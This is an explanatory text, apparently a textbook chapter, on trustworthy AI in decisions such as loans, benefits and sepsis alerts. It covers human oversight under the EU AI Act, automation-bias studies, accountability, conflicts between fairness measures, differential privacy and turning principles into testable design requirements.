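The argument is weaker for images and free text. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that point to similar known examples, but nobody has built a large language model whose full calculation a benefits clerk could follow. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. If a black box detects more cancers than an interpretable model, patients may reasonably prefer it. That is a strong reply when the question is whether a tool works on average, but Elena wants to know whether the bank made a mistake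 in her case.

Making a model easy to understand doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, possibly because they had more information to process.

Rudin's milder proposal seems hard to object to in lending. Lenders have used simple scorecards for decades, and a bank can easily compare one with its black box. If the black box turns out to be much better, the bank at least knows how much performance it would lose by using a readable model.

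### Forms of oversight and Article 14

People can oversee a system at several levels. A person "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect. A person "on the loop" watches the system as it runs and can intervene. A person "over the loop", whom the EU expert group called "in command", decides whether to use the system and for what. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining these levels according to the stakes. In a benefits office, for example, the director might approve the use of a chatbot, a supervisor might track its refusal rate and have the power to suspend it, and a clerk might approve each decision that would stop a family's income.

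Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people assigned to the task must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output,
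- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt.

The provider can build the safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff who have enough authority as well as competence and training. A junior clerk who needs her manager's permission to reject a draft probably wouldn't meet that standard.

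For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The second check helps less if both checks can fail for the same reason, for example if the second person sees that the first has approved the match.

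Article 14 requires the provider only to enable people to oversee the system, so a system can comply even if its overseers regularly fail. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) tries to make the duty more concrete with questions for recruitment systems, such as whether more than one person reviews each case and whether overseers' disagreements lead to changes in the system. An official European standard on oversight was still a draft in autumn 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

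### Whether a human check catches errors

A reviewer improves a system's results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a chatbot drafts 1,000 benefit decisions and gets 100 wrong. A clerk who corrects 30 of those but wrongly changes 20 of the 900 correct drafts leaves 90 errors. If she wrongly changes 40, she leaves 110, which is more than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

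*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so the loss would be about 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

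The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Across all the experiments, combinations outperformed the better of the two when that was the people (*g* = 0.46) and underperformed it when that was the AI (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. This complicates oversight, because organisations usually buy a system believing that it outperforms their staff.

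*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern with newer systems. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. People gained more from AI that explained itself, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the earlier review. The new result was exploratory, however, and other features of those experiments may account for it.

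These averages aren't enough to decide whether to keep a human reviewer. The experiments varied widely, and most measured accuracy or a similar score. A clerk may also learn that an applicant missed a deadline because she was in hospital, information the chatbot had no access to.

#### Discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done, either at adding numbers or at repaying a small loan.

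Some professionals made decisions without seeing a model's grades, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which model had produced them, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals often used their own judgement, but this did not remove the model's bias. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always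 following the model.

Managers might take more care over a real hiring decision than in a game with small payments, because they would work with the new colleague for years. But Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that the pressures of a real job could also make their decisions less fair.

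#### Medical trials

Several trials have given doctors deliberately wrong advice to test them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists in which the most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Training may not be enough to stop people from following incorrect AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three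 of the six recommendations. That group scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the difference on the other three cases was about 28 points.

Both studies compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference comes from the absence of right advice rather than harm from wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer each question alone before they saw an AI answer with its sources. Accuracy then rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

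The sources helped when the AI's advice was correct but made wrong advice more dangerous. When the AI was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. Still, a benefits office that makes its chatbot quote the relevant rule should check that the rule supports the draft, because a clerk may review a draft less carefully when it includes a quotation.

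Some results are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant helped people check whether court filings met specific requirements. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than a quarter. This kind of help probably suits narrow questions that a reviewer can check against a document. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI output in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of the 5,264, and in 12 of those 120, or one in ten, pathologists became less accurate because they adopted its error. That rate is much better than the mammogram results but not negligible.

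Human review can improve decisions, but it does not necessarily catch most of a system's errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

### Green's criticism and the proposed remedies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that research didn't support any of these approaches. An agency can escape a rule about solely automated decisions by adding a token human signature, people with discretion often overrule algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, and none of the policies defined "meaningful" precisely.

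Green also objects that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

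Judging by the later trials, Green probably overstates how uniformly people fail. He himself cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his main point still holds, that whether a particular check works is an empirical question and most of the policies treated it as settled.

Under one proposal, an agency would first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only if it won democratic approval. This would move the hardest judgement from a clerk with a queue of cases to people with time and authority. However, the process would be slow, and a majority might approve a system that mainly harms a minority.

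Other remedies change the reviewer's task. One is to require her to record a preliminary decision before she sees the system's, which Green considers promising. This takes longer, so an office might use it only for refusals. Another remedy is to give the system only the parts of the work it does better than she does. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments that divided the work this way, but caution that the association may not be causal.

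Warnings about particular cases can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were flawed. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. But if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make physicians more likely to accept it.

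An office can also estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage scans. Suppose it plants errors in 50 drafts in a month and the reviewers catch 15, or 30%. In the same month they correct 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 30 / 0.3 = 100 of them, and 70 got through. The office has to remove the planted drafts before they reach applicants, and the estimated rate will be too high if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones. Few oversight policies require offices to measure a detection rate.

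### Accountability when several suppliers are involved

Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for what a system did and provide redress, which means correcting the wrong, for example by reconsidering Elena's loan. In their survey, Cranefield and Oren list redress alongside compensation, sanctions and changes that prevent a repetition, and an apology with none of these would hardly count as accountability.

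Several organisations often contribute to the same harm, and each can blame another. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because a facial recognition system misidentified him. Three technology companies had helped produce the system, and Green recounts that representatives of all three blamed the police for poor investigation. The police chief also blamed the investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer.

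The chief had a point, since police can use an unreliable tool to generate leads if they investigate each one properly. But the department's leaders had chosen the tool and had not prevented officers from arresting someone on a match alone. In Green's view, the leaders and the vendors bore more of the responsibility than the officers who used it. Williams had to sue the city to get redress. In 2024, four years after his arrest, the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to forbid arrests based only on a facial recognition match.

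*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is named on a form but can't understand or change the system doesn't satisfy this condition. The Detroit officers could have investigated further, but they had no say in which system the city bought or how accurate it was.

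The refusal of Elena's loan could involve a similar chain of failures. Suppose the credit agency merged her file with that of a woman of the same name, the company that built the model never tested it on merged files, a contractor's software discarded the warning that the file had two dates of birth, and the bank let the model refuse loans without review. Each of the four could truthfully say that the others might have prevented the mistake.

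Elena shouldn't have to work out which of the four parties was most at fault. The bank made the decision and is the only one she chose to deal with, so it is the natural one to answer her, correct the decision and pay for any loss. It can then recover the cost from its suppliers according to their share of the blame. To do that, it needs contracts that give it access to their logs and require them to help investigate. Without these terms, the bank may be unable to find out why it refused her, and it will probably discover this problem only after she complains.

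## Fairness, privacy and conflicts between components

Elena can challenge her own refusal, but she can't tell from one letter whether the bank wrongly refuses women more often than men, and neither can a clerk who reviews one file at a time. Detecting unfairness between groups requires comparing many decisions, and researchers have proposed dozens of measures for doing so. Some of these measures conflict with each other, and fairness can also conflict with other components, such as privacy.

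### Measures of fairness

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that may contain an overpayment, and suspends payment while it investigates them. To check whether the model treats two ethnic groups fairly, the office can calculate four figures for each group:

- the base rate (*p*), the share of all claims that contain an overpayment,
- the true positive rate (TPR), the share of overpaid claims that the model flags,
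- the false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct claims that it flags anyway, and
- the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged claims that really contain an overpayment.

One measure of fairness, equal error rates, requires both groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR. A family whose claim is correct then runs the same risk of losing its payments in either group. Another measure, equal predictive value, requires the same PPV, so that a flagged claim is equally likely to contain an overpayment in either group. For models that produce a probability, the closest equivalent is calibration within groups. If the model gives a set of claims a 30% chance of containing an overpayment, about 30% of those claims should contain one in each group.

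These two measures were central to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides were right about the data. Criminal history did not fully explain the difference in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of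 the charge.

The problem is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s showed that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at the same time.

### Why the measures conflict

The formula for the odds after a sepsis alert also applies to these flags, since the TPR is the sensitivity and the FPR is one minus the specificity. The odds that a flag is right, PPV / (1 − PPV), therefore equal the odds before it, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplied by TPR / FPR. Rearranging gives

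FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the last two terms are the same as well. The false positive rates must then differ whenever the base rates do. With invented figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with an overpayment | 500 | 200 |
| Overpaid claims flagged (TPR 60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Correct claims flagged | 129 | 51 |
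| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 6% |

A family in Group A with a correct claim is four times as likely to lose its payments as a similar family in Group B.

The office can equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving something else up. If it lowers Group A's rate to 6% and keeps the positive predictive value at 70%, the model will catch only 15% of that group's overpayments. If it sets the false positive rate at 10% and the true positive rate at 60% in both groups, 86% of the flags in Group A will be right but only 60% of those in Group B. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal predictive values may be the best option in some cases. With COMPAS, equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive values equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

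Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores. A score can be calibrated within both groups, and have the same average in both among people with the same outcome, only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The second exception is slightly wider for a simple flag, because the formula gives both groups a false positive rate of zero whenever every flag is correct, even if the model misses some overpayments. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so the conflict would remain if clerks replaced the model.

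#### How large the conflict is

When base rates are close, the conflict may be too small to matter. If the base rates in the example were 25% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 6.4%. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) argues that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In its experiments on five real datasets, many models could meet three supposedly incompatible fairness measures at once if small gaps between groups were allowed, even when base rates differed moderately. Meeting all three was often easier when the organisation had only a few places or loans to give out.

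This makes the impossibility result much less of an obstacle in practice, but somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. If each group has 100,000 correct claims, a gap of five percentage points means that 5,000 more families in one group wrongly lose their payments for a time.

Better predictions help too. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that miscalibration within groups and differences in average scores between people with the same outcome, suitably weighted, add up to a fixed total:

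total unfairness = mean squared error × (Group A's share of positive cases − Group A's share of negative cases).

In the benefits example, Group A makes 71% of the overpaid claims and 38% of the correct ones, so the total unfairness is 0.33 times the model's mean squared error. Reducing that error by a third reduces the total by a third. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one measure to another, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total. So an office with money to spend on fairness may do better to collect more informative data than to adjust the scores. It should still check each measure separately, because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out and make the total small.

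Another proposal, which *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) attributes to Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, is to enforce the measures at different stages, with calibrated scores and equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. This can work, but the formula still applies to the decisions, so if base rates differ and some flags are wrong, a flag will be better evidence in one group than in the other.

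### What the measures leave out

All of these calculations take the base rates as given. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias in its framework and points out that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, and it can distort base rates. Suppose 20% of claims in both groups contain an overpayment, but for years the office investigated every claim from Group A and only half of those from Group B. If it recorded the unexamined claims as correct, its files show base rates of 20% and 10%. A model could satisfy equal predictive value on those files because they reflect the office's uneven investigations. Chouldechova gives a similar warning about her own results, because the data show only who was caught. In the FBI statistics she cites, American police had solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police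 catch offenders from one group more often, fairness tests may be misleading.

Computational and statistical bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, as when a sepsis alert is trained mostly on data from patients in large city hospitals. Fairness measures can detect this bias reasonably well if the test data include enough people from each group.

Human-cognitive bias affects how people read a model's output. A clerk might treat a flag on one family's claim as proof of fraud and a flag on another's as a probable typing error. The model's error rates would be the same for both families, so the office would also have to compare the clerks' final decisions.

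A system can also be unfair in ways that none of these measures cover. In an example from NIST, a system's predictions are reasonably balanced between groups, but people with disabilities cannot use it.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Another weakness of the measure is that each rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose 500 more people from Group A make very simple, correct claims, and the model flags none of them. The group's false positive rate falls from 26% to 13%, although the 129 families who wrongly lost their payments are no better off. That seems a good reason not to use the measure alone, but a rate four times as high in one group is still a good reason to investigate.

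### Privacy and small groups

To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, an office usually has to record people's ethnicity, which many people would prefer to keep private. The office can reduce the privacy risk by letting a separate team or an outside auditor hold the records, but someone still has to collect them.

NIST (2026) released version 1.1 of its *Privacy Framework*, a voluntary guide to managing risks from personal data, on 8 December 2026. NIST had expected to finish it about a year earlier, according to *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI* (2025), a note on the draft by the law firm Jones Day. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the framework's five functions, which cover identifying data and risks, assigning responsibility, controlling how the organisation uses data, communicating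 with people about it, and protecting it. An organisation using the framework compares its current practice with a target and works on the differences.

The new section on AI covers models that are trained on data people never agreed to share, infer sensitive details, or carry bias from training data into decisions. Harm can occur without a leak. For example, a smart electricity meter can reveal when a family is at home. An assessment may therefore find a problem in a system that complies with privacy law, and the organisation may decide to collect less data or drop a feature.

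#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a model or a published statistic can reveal about any one person's record. Let *M* be a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training a model, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

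Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, adding or removing one patient's record can therefore make any result only slightly more likely. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, the increase is at most 11%. With ε at 8, a result could become nearly 3,000 times as likely, so customers learn little from a company's claim of differential privacy unless the company also gives its ε. Nothing anyone later does with the results can weaken the guarantee.

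The guarantee does not stop a model from using general patterns to infer facts about individuals. If a model learns that certain purchases suggest pregnancy, it can use them to predict pregnancy in a customer whose data was not in its training data. Preventing the inferences that worry NIST therefore requires other safeguards, such as limits on what the organisation may predict.

Differential privacy is usually achieved by adding random noise, and the same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more than a large group's. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of sepsis cases in each ethnic group with ε set to 0.1. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to each count, which is 0.7% of the count for a group with 2,000 cases and 70% for a group with 20.

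Private training can also make a model learn less from the people it already serves worst. Each training record changes the model's settings, and records that the model predicts badly change them more. The standard private method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each record's change before adding noise. Suppose the change is 0.8 for a typical record and 4 for a record from a small and unusual group, and the cap is 1. The cap reduces the unusual record's influence from five times that of a typical record to 1.25 times.

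In 2019 Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov showed this effect in experiments. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate for darker-skinned people, and private training widened the gap. In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, Cresswell (2025) reviews later research that supports the finding and identifies the uneven effect of the cap as the main cause. More data will reduce the harm from noise, but not necessarily the harm from the cap, so a hospital that trains privately should compare accuracy for each group with and without the protection.

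Improving fairness can also weaken privacy. Methods that increase a small group's influence on a model can lead it to memorise that group's records, which makes it easier for an attacker to work out who was in the training data. Cresswell also cites tests of six defences against manipulated inputs, all of which made these privacy attacks more successful. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) treats some conflicts as unavoidable and argues that causal methods can reduce others. Engineers who improve one component would be wise to retest the others.

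### Accuracy and interpretability

Lists of conflicts between components often include the one between accuracy and interpretability. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) includes a version of this conflict among ten notable interactions. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a bank that identifies customers by voice, where a neural network is 5% more accurate than an older method but harder to explain. This illustration doesn't show how common the conflict is.

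Rudin found that simple models often match black boxes on tabular data with meaningful variables, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy and interpretability always conflict. Dai and Xiao (2025) point out in *Embracing Contradiction* that software can now list many models of nearly equal accuracy in minutes, at least for some simple types of model. If one of them is readable, the organisation can use it with almost no loss of accuracy.

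Elena's bank could test this directly. Suppose it ran its black box and a simple scorecard on 2,000 past loans. They disagree on 100, and the black box is correct on 55 of those, which makes it half a percentage point more accurate overall. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would do at least as well 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the bank must choose between accuracy and decisions people can follow. If the same proportions held for 20,000 loans, the difference would almost certainly be real. The bank would then have to decide whether an extra half a percentage point of accuracy justifies using a model whose decisions nobody can follow.

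Readability and performance conflict when no readable model performs about as well as the best black box for the people the system will serve. This is more likely with images or free text. An organisation can't know whether it faces this conflict until it has tried to build a readable model.

NIST notes that interpretability can also conflict with privacy. A system that explains a diagnosis by showing similar past patients may reveal private information about those patients.

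### Whether incompatible demands give any guidance

A critic could argue that these conflicts make the frameworks useless. If no system can fully meet all of a framework's requirements, a company can build what it likes and defend the result by citing whichever component it satisfies. NIST seems to concede part of this when it writes that analyses of trade-offs "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff".

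The argument overstates what frameworks require. NIST asks for fairness "with harmful bias managed", which is compatible with some difference in error rates. The demands are therefore mostly vague, not strictly contradictory, though critics can still object that they are vague enough to permit almost anything.

One reply is to set minimum standards for some components and make trade-offs only among the systems that meet them. Suppose the benefits office has four models to choose from:

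| Model | Overpayments caught | Gap in false positive rates | Can show a family its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 18 points | No |
| 2 | 64% | 6 points | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 3 points | Yes |
| 4 | 58% | 6 points | Yes |

If the office requires reasons and a gap of at most 10 points, it can't use Model 1. Model 4 is no better than Model 2 in any column and catches fewer overpayments, so there is no reason to choose it. That leaves Models 2 and 3. Model 2 catches four points more of the overpayments than Model 3, but its gap is three points larger. The office should therefore prefer Model 3 if it thinks one point of the gap matters more than 1.33 points of overpayments caught. Applying the components reduces four options to two and makes the remaining disagreement fairly precise, but can't settle it.

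The minimum standards may be incompatible with each other. This would happen, for example, if the office required both nearly equal error rates and nearly equal predictive values between groups with very different base rates. It would then have to relax one standard openly or not use the model.

Context can decide more than the critic allows, and the same model could be acceptable for one use but not for another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must choose a trade-off explicitly for each domain. If a flag leads to a suspended payment, wrong flags do most of the harm, which is a reason to prioritise false positive rates. If it leads to a phone call offering help with the form, the families the model fails to flag lose out, so the office should compare true positive rates instead.

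Dai and Xiao go further and welcome the inconsistency. They argue that conflicting measures represent different people's ideas of fairness, and that dropping one leaves its supporters unrepresented. They would keep every measure, set a tolerance for each and document where it came from. This is sensible for monitoring, because an organisation that tracks a single number tends to improve that number while everything else gets worse, but the office still has to choose a model.

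The remaining reply is to require the organisation to record its reasons. Sanderson and colleagues borrow six conditions from medical ethics for overriding one component in favour of another. The organisation must have a stronger justification for the favoured component, a realistic chance of achieving its purpose and no morally better alternative. It must also infringe the other component as little as possible, limit the ill effects and treat everyone affected impartially. The condition about alternatives may be the most useful to the benefits office, which could choose Model 3 and check a random sample of unflagged claims by hand to look for some of the overpayments the model misses.

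These conditions leave a lot to judgement. As Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge, one team may aim for the greatest total benefit and another for the benefit of the worst-off, and both could meet the conditions with different systems. Written reasons let an auditor or a family see which aim the office chose. They are much more useful if the office sets its limits before it sees the test results. Otherwise, it can pick a favourite model and then write limits that the model already meets.

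## From component to design requirement

A limit set before testing is only useful if the system can fail it. "The alert shall be robust" isn't useful because no test result would contradict it. In *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms (Position Paper)*, Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025) cite research in which developers struggled to relate the EU's data protection law to technical work, and they expect similar trouble with the AI Act. Turning a general goal into testable requirements can also be a long process. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, a consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) about a customer who wanted to operate a vehicle with one button. The consultant thought engineers would have to break the project into 250 testable parts.

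Some components are easier to measure than others. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) proposes metrics for technical principles such as robustness and for partly social ones such as fairness, but not for purely social ones such as accountability. A designer can still write an accountability requirement that an outsider can check, for example that a named doctor answers every complaint about the alert within five days.

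### Designing a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital's adult general wards treat 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 develop sepsis. Twenty nurses work each 12-hour shift, each caring for about seven patients. The hospital asks a team of nurses, doctors, engineers and former patients to specify a sepsis alert.

The team first identifies who the alert will affect and how it will be used. Nurses will answer the alert and doctors will act on it. Patients without sepsis are affected too, because they wait while a nurse checks a false alarm, and some will get antibiotics they don't need. The team decides the alert should warn nurses on these wards at least two hours before sepsis begins. The team excludes children and maternity patients, whose normal pulse and blood pressure differ, and intensive care, where staff already watch every patient closely.

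Then it lists possible harms. The alert could miss a case, or sound so often that nurses ignore it. It could also work worse for some patients. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, tend to read too high in people with darker skin, which could make a sick patient's score too low. If the laboratory is late with blood results, the score will depend on old ones.

Each harm needs a justified limit. Over the past year, the nurses, working without an alert, recognised 60% of cases two hours early. The nurses and former patients agree that an alert is worth its interruptions only if it misses at most 15% of cases. When the hospital tried an earlier product, nurses began silencing it once they got more than about one alarm per shift, so the team caps the average at that rate.

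The two limits seem incompatible at first. At the low threshold, the alert catches 45 of the 50 cases and falsely flags 200 other patients. The software recalculates every score hourly and sounds an alarm each time the score is high, with an average of ten alarms per flagged patient. That makes 245 × 10 = 2,450 alarms a month over 20 × 60 = 1,200 nurse shifts, or about two per nurse per shift. The high threshold reduces this to 0.8 but misses 15 of the 50 cases, or 30%.

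A design measure solves the problem by silencing a patient's alert for six hours after a nurse has checked that patient, unless the score rises further. This cuts the alarms to three per flagged patient, so the low threshold produces only 0.6 alarms per nurse per shift. If the team had discussed only the threshold, it would have accepted an unnecessary trade-off between missed cases and tired nurses.

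The engineers test this design on a year of old records with 600 cases of sepsis. It misses 60, or 10%, which is within the limit. But 20 of those misses are among the 120 Black patients (17%), and 40 are among the other 480 patients (8%). If the alert worked equally well for both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The team had required a miss rate of at most 15% in each group and a gap of at most five points, so the design fails both requirements. The engineers replace the oxygen reading with the patient's breathing rate.

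"Robust" can now have a testable meaning too. The team requires the alert to miss no more than 15% of cases when blood results are up to four hours late, and the engineers simulate delays in the old records. The miss rate rises to 12% with a two-hour delay and 19% with a four-hour delay. Instead of rebuilding the model, the team narrows the requirement to two hours. When results are later than that, the screen shows "no score" and an instruction for the nurse to examine the patient. Narrowing a requirement like this is reasonable only if someone checks the patients the alert no longer covers. Here the nurses do, which gives them some extra work.

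The engineers then test the revised design on a second year of records. Retesting it on the first year's records would prove less, because they chose their changes to fix errors in those records.

| Harm | Requirement | Design measure | Result, second year | Suspend the alert if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | At most 15% | Low threshold | 58 of 600 (9.7%) | It misses 12 or more of a month's 50 cases |
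| Too many alarms | At most 1 per nurse per shift on average | Six hours' silence after a check, unless the score rises | 0.6 | The average exceeds 1.5 for two weeks |
| Worse performance for Black patients | At most 15% missed, and at most 5 points above other patients | Breathing rate in place of oxygen reading | 14 of 120 (11.7%), against 44 of 480 (9.2%) | It misses 15 or more of the last 60 cases in this group |
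| Late blood results | At most 15% missed with results two hours late | "No score" after two hours | 12% | More than one patient in ten has no score for a week |

Old records can't show how nurses will react to the alert, so the hospital runs it silently for a month and then tries it on two wards before switching it on everywhere. From then on, a doctor reviews every sepsis case and counts how many the alert missed each month.

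Suspending the alert after 12 misses in a month is a compromise between catching faults quickly and switching off an alert that works properly. If the true miss rate stays at 10%, chance alone will produce 12 or more misses in about three months out of 1,000. If the rate has risen to 25%, perhaps because the laboratory has changed its equipment, there is a 62% chance that the count will reach 12 in the first month and an 85% chance that it will do so in at least one of the first two months. A trigger of 8 would detect that fault in the first month 95% of the time, but it would also switch off a properly working alert about once every eight months. Detection takes longer for small groups. Only about ten Black patients a month develop sepsis on these wards, so 60 cases take about six months to accumulate.

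Someone also needs the power to act on the rule. The hospital lets the manager on duty suspend the alert at any hour without asking the supplier. Nurses keep in practice with the paper charts they would use if the alert were suspended.

### NIST's four functions and the Playbook

NIST's framework divides the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Levene and colleagues describe mapping as establishing the context of a system's risks, measuring as analysing and monitoring them, and managing as directing resources to the most important ones. Governing covers how the whole organisation handles risk. NIST applies it to every stage of the work and applies the other three functions to particular systems. A hospital with ten AI systems could therefore have one policy on who may switch a system off, but it would need a separate list of harms for each system.

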